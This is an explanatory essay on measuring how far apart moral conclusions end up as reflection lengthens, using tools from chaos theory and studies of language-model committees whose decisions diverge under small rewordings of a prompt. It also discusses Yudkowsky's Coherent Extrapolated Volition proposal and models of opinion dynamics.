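# How the Spread of Moral Conclusions Changes with the Length of Reflection

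## What does it mean to measure spread against length of reflection?

Moral reflection is the process of revising one's moral views by testing principles against cases, considering objections, and giving up either a principle or a judgment when the two conflict. People do this, and researchers now have language models do something similar. A researcher can repeat the process from slightly different starting points and measure how far apart the conclusions are after a little reflection and after a lot. The resulting curve of spread against length bears on an old question in ethics, whether careful thought leads to one answer or to whichever answer the starting point happened to favour. Few researchers have measured this curve directly for moral conclusions.

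Suppose a researcher asks a language model to rate how wrong it is to break a promise to a dead friend when keeping it would do nobody any good. The scale runs from 0 (not wrong at all) to 100 (as wrong as an act can be). She words the same question in twenty ways and runs the model once on each. In each round of reflection, the model looks for the best objection to its current view, then keeps the view or changes it. She records each run's rating after rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

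Each of the twenty is a *run*, one complete process of reflection from a starting point to a conclusion. *Length*, written T, is how much reflection a run has had, measured here in rounds and in other studies in reasoning steps, tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) or hours. The *endpoint* is the moral position a run ends on, here the rating at round 16.

The rewording is a *perturbation*, a small change to the starting point that ought not to matter. The researcher decides which changes count as small, and the result depends on that decision. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, has readers imagine running experiments on modelled copies of their younger selves. They could learn what they would value if they had read the philosophers Derek Parfit or Peter Singer after the blog LessWrong instead of before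 it, or if they had first met the effective altruism community in San Francisco instead of Oxford. Changing the reading order leaves the reader with the same arguments at the end, but it is much less clear that the change of city ought not to matter, because it affects whom she talks to and therefore which arguments she hears.

*Spread*, D(T), is the average distance between the positions of all pairs of runs at length T. With R runs there are R(R − 1)/2 pairs, so

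D(T) = [2 / (R(R − 1))] × the sum of d(xᵢ(T), xⱼ(T)) over all pairs of runs i and j,

where xᵢ(T) is the position of run i at length T and d is the distance between two positions. On the 0–100 scale d is the difference between two ratings. For positions in words somebody has to choose a distance measure, and a different choice can change the shape of the curve.

D can be the same whether the runs split into two groups or spread out evenly, which is a good reason to plot the individual ratings next to the curve of D against length. If three runs give ratings of 40, 50 and 70, the distances between them are 10, 20 and 30, which add up to 60. Multiplying by 2/(3 × 2) = 1/3 gives D = 20 points. If the middle run moves from 50 to 40, the distances become 0, 30 and 30, and D is still 20, although two of the runs now agree completely. With twenty runs, D is about 21 points if ten settle at 30 and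 ten at 70, and also if all twenty are evenly spaced over a range of 57 points.

Interpreting a spread of 20 points also requires comparing it with other spreads. The *noise floor* is the spread among reruns from an identical start. To measure it, the researcher gives the model the same wording twenty times; the ratings differ because language models usually pick their words partly at random. If identical reruns lie 18 points apart, the rewording has had very little effect. The *unrelated-start spread* is the spread among runs that begin from quite different positions, such as a conviction that promises always bind and a conviction that only consequences count. Researchers use it to judge *saturation*, the levelling off of spread once it has no more room to grow. Ratings scattered evenly at random over the whole scale lie about 33 points apart on average, and the maximum for twenty runs is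 about 53, reached when half are at each end. A *transient* is behaviour early in a run that does not last, such as a burst of disagreement in the first two rounds that later rounds undo.

### Reading the same runs, or stopping separate ones

The researcher above read the same twenty runs five times, and plotting D at those readings gives a *within-run curve*. She could instead have started a hundred runs, sorted them at random into five groups of twenty, and told each group to stop at a different length. Plotting the spread among each group's endpoints gives an *assigned-length curve*. Both curves have rounds on the horizontal axis, but they need not agree.

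One reason is that reasoners pace themselves. A reasoner that knows it has sixteen rounds may spend the first four listing considerations and commit to nothing until late, whereas one told to finish at round 4 has done all its weighing by then. Suppose that nearly every long run sits at a provisional 50 after four rounds. The within-run curve is then close to zero at T = 4, while the assigned-length curve, which consists of firm verdicts, might be at 15 points. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how far a long reflection has got by round 4, and the second measures what four rounds of reflection produce.

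The other reason is that asking for a view partway through can affect what follows. Someone who has to state a view at round 4 may defend it at round 8 for the sake of consistency, which would keep the runs' conclusions apart, or the request may make her notice that she has no settled view. With a language model, the researcher can avoid this by copying the transcript at round 4, asking the copy for a rating and letting the original continue, but this is impossible with a person. Assigning each run a single length avoids the problem, but it requires five times as many runs and adds some chance variation, since the groups at different lengths contain different runs.

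In both designs the experimenter sets the length. If the reasoner instead decides when to stop, the curve mixes the effect of reflecting longer with the effect of whatever made the reasoner continue. Suppose half of the twenty wordings make the promise case look simple, and the model stops after two rounds with ratings 4 points apart. The other half make it look hard, and the model continues for sixteen rounds and ends with ratings 20 points apart. Spread then seems to rise with length from 4 points to 20, even though the ratings under the hard wordings may have been 20 points apart since the first round.

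### What happens to small differences

Much of the interest in the curve comes from the mathematics of change over time, which has precise terms for what happens to a small difference. The *state* of a run is everything that determines what the run does next. For a moral run, that would include its judgments about cases, its principles, and the arguments it has considered and has yet to consider. The rating is only a small part of the state. Two runs can both have a rating of 50, one because no argument has moved it and the other because two strong arguments balance each other, and the next objection may move them in opposite directions.

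An *attractor* is a position, cycle or region where runs from many nearby starting points settle, and its *basin* is the set of starting points that lead to it. The usual picture is rain on a mountain range, where the side of the ridge a drop lands on determines which lake it reaches. In the promise case, one attractor might be the view that a promise lapses when the person it was made to dies, and another the view that the promise still binds. A run that keeps swinging between the same two arguments has settled into a cycle.

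A difference between runs can also grow. If two runs start 0.01 points apart and the gap doubles at every step, it is 0.32 points after five steps, too small for anyone to notice. It reaches 10.24 points after ten steps and 81.92 after thirteen, when it can't double again on a 100-point scale. Starting ten times closer together, at 0.001 points, delays this growth by only three or four steps.

The *Lyapunov exponent* measures such growth as the long-run average rate at which a vanishingly small difference between two runs grows or shrinks. If a gap that starts at d(0) is roughly d(0) × e^(λT) after T steps, the exponent is λ. A gap that doubles each step has an exponent of ln 2, or about 0.69 per step, and one that halves has an exponent of about −0.69. The same rate over a limited stretch of a run is a *finite-time Lyapunov exponent*, (1/T) × ln(d(T)/d(0)). Over the first ten steps of the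 example it is ln(10.24/0.01)/10, again about 0.69. The rate is seldom this steady in real systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) stresses that the full exponent is defined in the limit of infinite time, and that over finite stretches neighbouring paths in a chaotic system draw together in some regions and apart in others.

*Chaos* here means bounded deterministic change that never settles into a repeating pattern and in which tiny differences grow exponentially on average. Deterministic means that the same state always leads to the same future. A doubling gap is not enough to make a system chaotic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a rule that multiplies a number by a constant greater than 1 at each step. If the constant is 2, starting values of 1.00 and 1.01 become 2.00 and 2.02, then 4.00 and 4.04, and after ten steps 1,024 and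 1,034.24. The gap doubles every time, but both numbers grow without limit, so the system is not bounded. A chaotic system must pull paths apart and also fold them back into a limited space. According to the encyclopedia, mathematicians and physicists have not agreed on one exact definition, so a claim that reflection is chaotic should include the definition its author has in mind.

### Why it matters whether trifles decide

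Moral philosophers' standard account of reflection is reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls introduced. A person adjusts general principles and judgments about cases to one another until they agree. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, someone who meets a counterexample may either amend the principle or give up the judgment. Two nearly identical runs can therefore diverge at any such conflict. Philosophers also disagree about how strongly a person's initial judgments should constrain her. Catherine Elgin gives them a presumption in their favour, which would tend to keep runs near their starting points, while Michael DePaul allows a complete moral conversion along the way.

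The method doesn't have a natural stopping point either. In its "wide" version, the person considers every principle that might plausibly fit her judgments, along with all the arguments for each, and Rawls doubted that anyone can reach equilibrium this way. New arguments suggest new variants of a principle, which lead to more arguments. So a real run ends when the time or budget runs out, and its endpoint may not be an equilibrium.

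Some writers use "reflective equilibrium" for a temporary state of agreement among one's views, and others for a final state that no further argument would disturb. A person need not have exactly one final state. She might have several, and reach one or another depending on the order in which she meets the arguments, or she might have none, if her views keep moving from one basin to another each time she goes back over old arguments. Strictly, a deterministic run never leaves its basin, so such movement means that something outside keeps pushing the run, or that the supposed basins are parts of one larger region. Several final states are at least easy to produce in a model. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated communities in which every agent was certain to reach its own equilibrium, and still found it surprisingly hard to get a community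 to converge on a small number of them.

This worry matters outside philosophy once someone proposes to act on the values people would hold after ideal reflection. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), the best-known proposal of this kind, proposes that a very powerful AI should begin by working out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

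He also used the word "spread", in a similar but not identical sense. For him it covers cases where a person's extrapolated volition, the wishes she would arrive at, becomes unpredictable, intractable or random. For example, you might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute. His spread depends on how many outcomes remain probable, and D(T) is one way to estimate something like it by rerunning the process. He distinguished spread from "muddle", which is self-contradiction, and from "distance", which is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person's present self. His distance is measured from the start of reflection, whereas D(T) uses the distances between runs, so D(T) could be zero even if every run ended far from where it started.

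In Yudkowsky's account, more reflection can widen or narrow spread. A person who hasn't decided what kind of person to be carries that uncertainty into many later decisions, so extrapolating her wish to be better could widen her spread. Extrapolation could also narrow spread, as in his example of someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City who, as a nicer person, would predictably move to Australia. He called all these quantities ad hoc and gave no formula for them.

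The right response to large spread depends on how large it is. Where humanity's course is not yet predictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. As spread grows, the case for acting should also weaken faster than the case for refraining. If our distant future selves had an 80% chance of prizing cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. When spread and muddle together grow too high, the AI "does not guess" but leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. He granted that enough spread would defeat the proposal, because there would be no such thing as what humanity wanted, even for emergency help.

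He had a reply to part of this. Individuals may be unpredictable even when a population is predictable, and an extrapolation might give 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some point. In the terms used here, D(T) could be large when each run is one person's reflection, but tiny when each run is a whole society's reflection and the position is the share of people who agree. Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, relies on this kind of agreement, since the AI would act only to the extent that most people, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same things. Nearly everyone might want not to become paperclips but agree on little else, so each question would need its own curve.

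Yudkowsky was not worried by trifles in themselves. He expected that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might shape the far future, and he did not mind if different starting definitions of volition led to different self-consistent attractors, so long as people ended up somewhere good to live. That seems reasonable if all the attractors are good. We cannot use D(T) to check this, because it measures only how far apart the endpoints are.

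Yudkowsky's proposal uses the length of reflection in one more place, where I think the curve matters most. If people's wishes failed to cohere at first, he would have let the AI vary how far it extrapolates until they did, within a small search and with a human "Last Judge" to check the answer. Suppose spread falls to 5 points at eight rounds and is back at 20 by sixteen. A search that stopped at eight rounds would find coherence that eight more rounds would have undone.

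## Does growing spread show that reflection is chaotic?

Suppose the twenty runs on the broken promise lie 2 points apart after the first round of reflection, 4 after the second, 8 after the third and 16 after the fourth. This growth does not by itself show that moral reflection is chaotic or that its conclusions depend on trivial details.

There is a serious case that growing spread shows reflection is chaotic. In a chaotic system a small difference grows, on average, as D(T) = D(0) × e^(λT), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent and is positive. Taking logarithms gives ln D(T) = ln D(0) + λT, so the growth is a straight line with slope λ on a logarithmic vertical axis. Such a line means that the gap widens in proportion to its current size. We might expect this of reflection, because each change of mind affects which objections come up later. Making the starting points more alike would also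 do little to delay the spread, as in the earlier example of the doubling gap. Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani's *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* estimates the time a difference δ takes to grow to a size Δ as (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ).

The closest real experiment concerns policy choices, not moral conclusions. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five language-model agents discuss policy questions for 20 rounds. They computed the average distance between the committees' mean preferences with the same formula as D(T), fitted a straight line to its logarithm over rounds 3 to 20, and took a positive slope to indicate exponential separation. In one set of runs, they removed all chance from the computation, so the same prompt always produced the same discussion. Harmless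 rewordings of the prompt still made the committees' preferences diverge, often leading to different decisions. They rightly do not claim to have proved chaos, because several other processes also make spread grow.

### Random walks, drift and boundaries

In a random walk, each run takes a random step every round, independent of its earlier steps and of the other runs. For example, a reasoner might think of one new consideration per round, for or against keeping the promise, and move her rating by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. The variance of the gap between two such runs rises by 2 × 3² = 18 each round, so the typical gap grows as the square root of the number of rounds. If the steps follow a bell curve and the runs start together, the average gap is 3.4 points after one round, 6.8 after four and 13.5 after sixteen. The steps are equally random whether two runs are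 far apart or agree, so a wide gap does not make the gap grow faster.

Runs can also drift steadily in different directions. One wording might mention the dead friend's family, and its run rises by a point each round as new reasons of loyalty come up. Another wording might emphasize the burden of keeping the promise, and its run falls by a point each round. The gap then grows linearly, by 2 points a round.

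Linear growth can also come from a tiny difference that never changes. *Defining Chaos* (Hunt and Ott, 2015) describes a rule with two angles. At each step, the first angle advances by a fixed amount and the second advances by the current value of the first. If two runs start with slightly different first angles, that difference stays constant and moves their second angles apart by the same amount every step. The runs separate, but the Lyapunov exponents are zero. Hunt and Ott do not count this as chaos, partly because linear separation hinders prediction much less than exponential separation does.

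A boundary between two basins is the hardest rival to rule out, because it produces real exponential growth. Take the rule

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.2 × (x(t) − x(t)³),

where t counts steps and x is a moral position, with −1 for the firm view that the promise has lapsed and 1 for the firm view that it still binds. At −1, 0 and 1 the bracket is zero, so a run that starts there stays there. A run that starts between 0 and 1 climbs to 1, and a run that starts between −1 and 0 falls to −1.

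Two runs start at 0.001 and −0.001. Close to 0 the cubic term is negligible, so each step multiplies both positions, and the gap between them, by about 1.2. The gap grows from 0.002 to 0.012 after ten steps, 0.077 after twenty and 0.46 after thirty. At a constant 20 percent a step it would reach 2 in 38 steps, but the cubic term slows the growth, so the gap is 1.5 at step 38 and 1.97 at step 45, and then levels off at 2. A researcher who plotted the gap over the first thirty steps on a logarithmic axis would see an almost perfect straight line and report a growth rate of 0.18 per step.

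This system is not chaotic, because both runs end at stable points. A run nudged slightly away from 1 returns to it, and each step leaves about 60 percent of the remaining distance. Growth also depends on where the runs start. Runs that start at 0.500 and 0.502 have the same initial gap of 0.002. The gap widens to 0.0021 in the first step, drops below 0.002 by the third, and is about 0.0002 after ten, as both runs settle at 1.

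The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a physical version of this, Henri Poincaré's example of a cone balanced on its tip. The slightest touch determines which way the cone falls, but it is unstable only at that one point, whereas chaos usually requires instability at nearly every point in a region.

### Tests that separate the rivals

One curve is often not enough to tell these processes apart, so a researcher can rerun the experiment with each pair's starting positions closer together, with the same random draws for both runs of a pair, or from other starting positions. The table gives the expected result in each case while the runs can still move further apart.

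| Process | Growth of spread | Starts ten times closer | Same random draws for both runs | Where growth occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaos | Exponential | A fixed number of extra steps to reach a given gap | Growth continues | From nearly every start in the region |
| Random walk | Square root of T | Almost no change | Gap stays at its initial size | From every start |
| Steady drift, with directions set by the wording | Linear | Almost no change | Growth continues | Wherever directions differ |
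| Boundary between basins | Exponential, then level | A fixed number of extra steps, if the pair still straddles the boundary | Growth continues | Near the boundary |

Exponential growth in spread appears as a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. Square-root and linear growth from a negligible initial gap appear as straight lines when both axes are logarithmic, with slopes of 1/2 and 1. A researcher should compare these fits, because a positive slope on the first kind of plot shows only that spread is growing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that one can fit an exponential to any growth.

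Shimao and colleagues also ran committees on commercial services, where repeated runs of the same prompt differ. On a health-financing question, they found slopes of 0.022, 0.052, 0.054 and 0.095 per round for four kinds of committee. At a slope of 0.022, spread takes 31 rounds to double, which is longer than the whole discussion. The same fit over rounds 3 to 20 would give a slope of 0.051 if spread grew as the square root of the round number, and 0.102 if it grew in proportion to the round number. The committees' spread may not have come from a random walk, but the slopes alone do not rule that out.

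Square-root growth doesn't rule out chaos either, because a chaotic system can produce it. Cecconi and colleagues describe a regular rotating system that receives weak pushes from a chaotic one. They gave two copies a tiny difference in the chaotic part. The difference in the rotating part first grew exponentially, but once the two chaotic parts were no longer correlated, their pushes acted like random noise and the difference grew only as the square root of time. A moral rating might behave the same way if it is a slowly changing summary of a quickly changing train of thought.

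Experimenters rarely see either pattern clearly. In *Detecting barriers to transport*, Boffetta, Lacorata and colleagues studied particles that drift in ocean and air currents. Nearby particles are carried by the same current and separate exponentially, while distant ones are carried by unrelated currents and separate as in a random walk. In most realistic data, they write, the particles start too far apart to show the exponential pattern and have too little room to show the random walk. Moral ratings have the same two problems, because we don't know how large a change a rewording makes at the start, and a 100-point scale limits how far ratings can spread.

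In the initial-size test, the researcher starts pairs of runs at several distances apart and records how long each pair takes to reach a fixed gap. If the gap doubles every step, starting the runs ten times closer adds about 3.3 steps, so the time lengthens in proportion to the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the starting distance. In the random walk above, a typical (root-mean-square) gap reaches 12 points after eight rounds whether the runs start 0.01 or 0.0001 points apart. In Hunt and Ott's rule with two angles, runs that start ten times closer take ten times as long. To indicate chaos, the time must therefore lengthen by a fixed number of steps with each tenfold reduction in δ.

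The two-basin rule passes this test if the two runs always start on opposite sides of 0. Each tenfold reduction in their starting difference then adds about 12.6 steps. The rule fails if one run always starts at 0.001 and the other starts progressively closer to it. Once the second run also starts above 0, both end at 1, so any smaller difference has no lasting effect. In a chaotic system, shrinking the difference only delays its effect, no matter how small it gets.

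This test is easy to apply to equations but hard to apply to reflection, because there is no scale for the size of a change in wording. Giving each run a provisional starting rating, such as 50 or 50.1, would provide a scale, although a difference that small might not affect the model's answer.

A researcher who controls a language model can give two runs the same random numbers for picking their words. In a pure random walk, both runs would then take identical steps and any initial gap between them would never change, whereas in a chaotic system the gap would still grow.

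The choice can determine whether a system looks chaotic. *Fluctuation-Response Relation and modeling in systems with fast and slow dynamics* (2007) cites simulations in which the same system looks regular when two neighbouring runs share their noise and chaotic when they do not. Under separate noise, two runs that start close together can end in different valleys, like the positions 1 and −1 above. A negative exponent therefore means a process is predictable only if one knows the random draws, as *Characterization of chaos in random maps* points out.

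Specialists disagree about which measure to prefer. Hunt and Ott study how a system responds to one particular sequence of outside influences, which calls for shared draws. *On the concept of complexity in random dynamical systems* argues that independent draws are the more natural indicator of complexity. Shared draws seem right for testing whether reflection is chaotic, because independent draws would add some of the divergence the experimenter is trying to explain. Independent draws are better for finding out whether anyone could predict a person's conclusions, since nobody can relive a period of reflection with the same accidents.

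Once two runs of a language model differ by a word, a shared random number picks from two different lists of candidate words and no longer pushes both runs in the same direction. If the spread still grows with shared draws, the runs are sensitive to their own text, but the other tests are still needed to tell whether this sensitivity amounts to chaos.

Noise can also imitate chaos when the gaps are larger than the noise. Cecconi and colleagues compared a chaotic rule, which stretches small gaps by a factor of 2.4 per step, with a noisy imitation of it. They built the imitation from thousands of short pieces, each of which brings neighbouring points closer together, and added random noise of about 0.0001. With independent noise in the two runs, the growth rates of the two systems were practically indistinguishable at gaps between the size of the noise and 1, and differed only at smaller gaps.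 *Chaos or Noise* explains that the Lyapunov exponent would distinguish a deterministic process from a random one if data had unlimited resolution, but real data never do. If the noise floor for moral ratings is 18 points, as in the example of identical reruns, a researcher can learn very little about growth from 1 point to 10.

**Typical starts or only special ones.** The researcher should choose starting positions from across the whole range and look at each pair separately, because a few separating pairs can dominate an average. If starts in the two-basin rule are spread evenly between −1 and 1, only about one pair in a thousand at a distance of 0.002 lies on opposite sides of 0. If nineteen runs end at 1 and one ends at −1, D is 0.2, and all of it comes from the 19 of 190 pairs that include the run ending at −1.

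Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, looked for such places in a committee of language-model agents, again on policy questions. Their model always chose the word fragment with the highest score, so it was at a boundary whenever the top two scores were nearly equal. They slightly altered the model's internal activity at chosen points and checked whether the next ten fragments changed. The fragments changed in 604 of 5,120 trials at near-ties, and in none of the 2,560 trials where the leading fragment was well ahead. They then selected fifteen changed responses and let the discussions run to the end. The text continued to differ in all fifteen, but preferences or the decision changed in only four, and three of those ended with a different decision.

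They describe this as an event over a limited time, not as evidence of chaos. It looks more like the effect of a boundary, although a long discussion contains many near-ties and therefore many boundaries. A committee that kept crossing them without settling would be much closer to chaos than the two-basin rule, in which a run enters one basin and stays there.

### What chaos requires besides growth

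The usual diagnosis of chaos requires more than exponential growth over a limited time. The motion must also be bounded and recurrent, meaning that a run keeps coming back near earlier positions without settling into a cycle. Hunt and Ott suggest that in practice we can think of a chaotic attractor as a bounded attractor with a positive Lyapunov exponent, on which a single path eventually comes as close as one likes to every point.

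The rule x(t+1) = 4 × x(t) × (1 − x(t)), a standard example of chaos, has all of these features. Its Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, so small gaps double on average. Runs that start at 0.300 and 0.301 are at 0.043 and 0.620 after ten steps, though the gap between them shrinks at the third and ninth steps. The runs never leave the interval from 0 to 1, and typical runs never come to rest. In the two-basin rule, by contrast, a run passes the unstable point 0 once and does not return.

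Hunt and Ott propose a quantity, *expansion entropy*, that captures this difference. It combines how much small gaps have stretched with the share of starts that have stayed in a chosen region, and they define chaos as a positive growth rate of the combination. Under the two-basin rule, gaps between runs that start within 0.1 of 0 grow by about 1.2^T after T steps, but the share of runs still in that region shrinks by the same factor, so the expansion entropy is zero. Under the chaotic rule, gaps also stretch but no run leaves the interval, so the expansion entropy is positive.

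Hunt and Ott's definition also covers systems that a looser reading of "never settles" would miss. They give a rule under which almost every run ends at the same fixed point, but some starting points between 0 and 1 lead to chaotic motion that never ends. At each step, a sixth of the runs still in that interval leave it. Hunt and Ott call the system chaotic because its expansion entropy is positive (ln 2), even though a typical run is erratic only for a while. Anyone who claims that reflection is chaotic should therefore say whether they mean typical runs or the rule as a whole.

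Schreiber recounts in *Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods* that early enthusiasm led researchers to report chaos in the atmosphere, financial markets, the heart and the brain, and that critics then found faults in their methods. In his view, positive evidence of chaos would include uncertainty that grows exponentially over a certain period and a deterministic model, built from the data, that predicts new values. Only exceptional data sets provide evidence this clear, and all of them come from laboratory experiments designed to study chaos.

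Evidence is missing on what runs of moral reflection do after they separate. Suppose half of the promise runs conclude that the promise binds and half that it lapsed, and further objections change none of these conclusions. The moral conclusion would then have depended on the wording of a question, which is worrying, but the reflection would not be chaotic.

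## What does it show when spread levels off, shrinks, or rises and then falls?

Ratings on a 100-point scale can't keep moving apart, so growing spread has to slow down eventually. Meteorologists have the same problem with errors in weather forecasts, and they often describe the slowing with the logistic growth law,

dD/dt = λD(1 − D/Dmax).

dD/dt is how fast spread grows, λ is its growth rate while it is still small, and Dmax is the level at which growth stops. When D is tiny, the bracket is close to 1 and spread grows exponentially. The growth rate falls to λ/2 when D is half of Dmax and to zero when D reaches Dmax. Suppose the twenty promise runs start 2 points apart, with λ = 0.5 per round and Dmax = 33, the spread of ratings scattered evenly over the scale. D is then 10.7 points after four rounds, 25.7 after eight and 32.8 after sixteen. Exponential growth would give 14.8 points after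 four rounds and an impossible 109 after eight.

*When is logistic error growth a spectral reduction?* (Peña, 2026) traces the slightly different ways researchers have used the law. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz applied it in 1982 to the size of forecast errors, but many later researchers applied it to the square of that size. If the squared distance between two runs obeys the law with rate λ, the distance D itself grows at a rate of λ/2 at first, and its growth slows in proportion to D²/Dmax² instead of D/Dmax. Two researchers could therefore report growth rates that differ by a factor of two for the same runs.

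If spread is logistic, ln(D/(Dmax − D)) rises by λ every round, so its plot against length is a straight line. Peña (2026), in *Logit-Koopman coordinates*, plotted this quantity for two versions of a simplified model of the atmosphere, with 200 simulated forecasts in each, and the lines were nearly straight. He also points out that other growth laws become straight lines on their own scales, so a researcher who picks a scale has already assumed a law. Under the Gompertz law, for example, spread also levels off, but it grows fastest at 37 percent of Dmax rather than the logistic 50 percent. Five readings of twenty noisy runs would rarely be enough to tell the two laws apart.

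We can't estimate Dmax from early readings either. In the example above, D after two rounds is 4.9 points if Dmax is 33 and 5.1 points if Dmax is 53, the largest spread twenty runs can have. Peña avoids this problem by taking his ceiling from a separate long simulation before looking at the growth curves.

### The height of the plateau

The level at which spread stops growing is more informative than the shape of the curve before that, provided there is something to compare the level with. For chaotic systems, *Prediction Errors and Local Lyapunov Exponents* compares forecast errors with the typical distance between unrelated points on the attractor. A forecast is worthless once its error is as large as that distance. Similarly, *Routes to long-term atmospheric predictability in reduced-order coupled ocean-atmosphere systems* (2019) notes that once errors stop growing, a state picked at random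 from the attractor does about as well as a forecast that started from the true conditions.

For moral runs, the relevant comparison is the unrelated-start spread at the same length. Suppose runs that began from opposed convictions about promises are 25 points apart on average at round 16. If the twenty reworded runs have also levelled off at 25 points, knowing that they all began with the same question no longer helps predict their conclusions. If they have levelled off at 8 points, their divergence is bounded, meaning that the wording still makes a limited difference.

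The yardstick has to come from many starting points, because a run of reflection may stay in one basin for good, and then even a very long run would show only the spread within that basin. Peña's single long simulation is enough for a system in which every run eventually visits the whole attractor.

Equal averages can also be misleading. Suppose ten of the wordings always lead to a rating of 30 and the other ten always lead to 70, while the unrelated starts also split evenly between 30 and 70. Both groups have a spread of about 21 points, yet the wording determines every conclusion in the first group. The researcher can check for this by running each wording several times. If reruns of the same wording keep landing on the same side, their conclusions still depend on where they started.

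### Four ways to get a plateau

**Chaos inside a small region.** Take the chaotic rule from the last section, x(t+1) = 4 × x(t) × (1 − x(t)), and suppose that a run's rating is 50 + 10x. The ratings never settle, but they always stay between 50 and 60. Two unrelated runs are about 4 points apart on average, so spread levels off at about 4 points even though the reflection is fully chaotic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that all finite uncertainties level off at the diameter of the attractor, which here is 10 points, the greatest possible distance between two runs. That is too high when spread is an average over pairs.

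Low plateaus can also be temporary. Wernecke, Sándor and Gros (2016), in *How to test for partially predictable chaos*, studied Lorenz's equations for a heated fluid at a setting where runs travel round a loop and wander chaotically within a thin band along it. When two runs started a hundred-millionth of a unit apart, the distance between them grew exponentially to about the width of the band, then levelled off. The correlation between the runs kept falling, but so slowly that at that pace it would take about 55,000 units of time to vanish, compared with 25 at a setting with strong chaos. A trip round the loop takes about 2.2 units, so an experimenter who watched a hundred trips would see a flat line and could easily mistake it for the final level.

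Wernecke and his co-authors also offer a test to distinguish such a plateau from regular motion. They started pairs of runs at distances between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁴ and compared the distances much later. In both kinds of chaos, the late distance did not depend on the starting distance. In a regular cycle, it was proportional to the starting distance, because the two runs followed each other around the cycle indefinitely. *Chaos in time delay systems, an educational review* (2019) reports the same contrast in equations where the rate of change depends on the past as well as the present. The test is for deterministic systems and fails when there is noise.

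**Noise with a pull toward a centre.** Take the rule

x(t+1) = 0.9 × x(t) + noise,

where the noise is a fresh random number each step, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The factor 0.9 pulls every run back toward 0. Two runs start from exactly the same point and receive independent noise. After one step, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.1, or 0.14. At each later step the variance of the gap shrinks to 0.81 of its size and gains 0.02 from the new noise. The standard deviation is 0.26 after five steps and 0.30 after ten, and it approaches √(0.02/0.19), about 0.32.

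This rule shrinks any difference between runs that receive the same noise, so a gap of 1 falls to 0.35 after ten steps and 0.12 after twenty. The Lyapunov exponent for shared noise is ln 0.9, or −0.105 per step. Yet a researcher who fitted an exponential to the growth in spread between the first and fifth steps would get about +0.15 per step. The plateau also passes the test for chaos that Wernecke and his co-authors propose, since it is 0.32 whatever the starting gap. It equals the unrelated-start spread too, because runs that begin at 5 and −5 come together until they are as far apart as the rest. A plateau at the unrelated-start spread therefore shows that the starting point no longer affects the spread, but the cause may be random disturbance rather than chaos. Identical reruns can help distinguish the two, since in this example the noise floor rises along the same curve as the spread.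 With a language model, the researcher can also use shared random draws, with the complications described in the last section.

Spread can level off when runs settle in different basins. In the two-basin rule, the gap between runs on opposite sides of the boundary levelled off at 2 because each run had reached its own resting place, where it stays. The height of the plateau depends on how far apart the resting places are and how many runs go to each.

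**The end of the answer scale.** *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), a study of moral judgment in groups of language models, has the models rate decisions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), so two runs can differ by at most 6 points. Once one run has reached 1 and another 7, further reflection may strengthen each view or add new grounds for it, but it cannot widen the gap. D reaches its maximum, about 3.2, when twenty runs split evenly between the two ends, compared with about 2.3 when answers are spread evenly over all seven points. A plateau near 3 may therefore reflect the limit of the scale. The researcher could check whether the runs are still changing in ways the scale cannot record, for instance by asking how much the agent would have to gain before the act became acceptable.

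### Runs that draw together

Shrinking spread has a simple mathematical model. A *fixed point* is a position that a rule leaves where it is. A rule is a *contraction* if each step reduces the distance between any two positions to at most some fraction k of its size, with k below 1. Such a rule on the number line has exactly one fixed point, and every run ends up there. Suppose each round of reflection moves a rating one fifth of the way toward 60, so that

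x(t+1) = 0.8 × x(t) + 12.

Runs that start at 20 and 90 are 7.5 points apart after ten rounds. After twenty, they are 0.8 points apart and both close to 60.

Here all starting points lead to one attractor. Runs can also come closer together by settling into a few groups, which is a very different result for anyone who hopes that reflection leads to one answer. Models of opinion in groups show how easily a single cluster can become several, or several become one. *The bridges to consensus* (2021) describes the Hegselmann–Krause model, in which each agent has an opinion on a numerical scale. At every step, each agent moves to the average of its own opinion and all opinions within a fixed distance of it, called the confidence range. Eventually the opinions stop changing.

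Suppose six agents have opinions of 10, 20, 30, 60, 70 and 80, and at each step every agent moves to the average of all opinions within a confidence range of 15 from its own. After two steps, three agents are at 20 and three at 70. If the range is 45, opinions from both sides influence the agents in the middle, and all six are at 45 after three steps. According to *Dynamical phase transitions in Hegselmann-Krause model of opinion dynamics and consensus* (2014), the number of groups changes at critical values of the range. In the related model of voters in *A dynamical model of opinion formation in voting processes under bounded confidence* (2018), the population always ends in two clusters, at −1 and 1, apart from special unstable configurations. These models concern opinions in general, not moral conclusions, and their agents influence each other, whereas runs of reflection are usually separate.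 Baumgaertner and Lassiter also found sorting in their simulated communities, where all agents reached an equilibrium but rarely settled on the same few equilibria.

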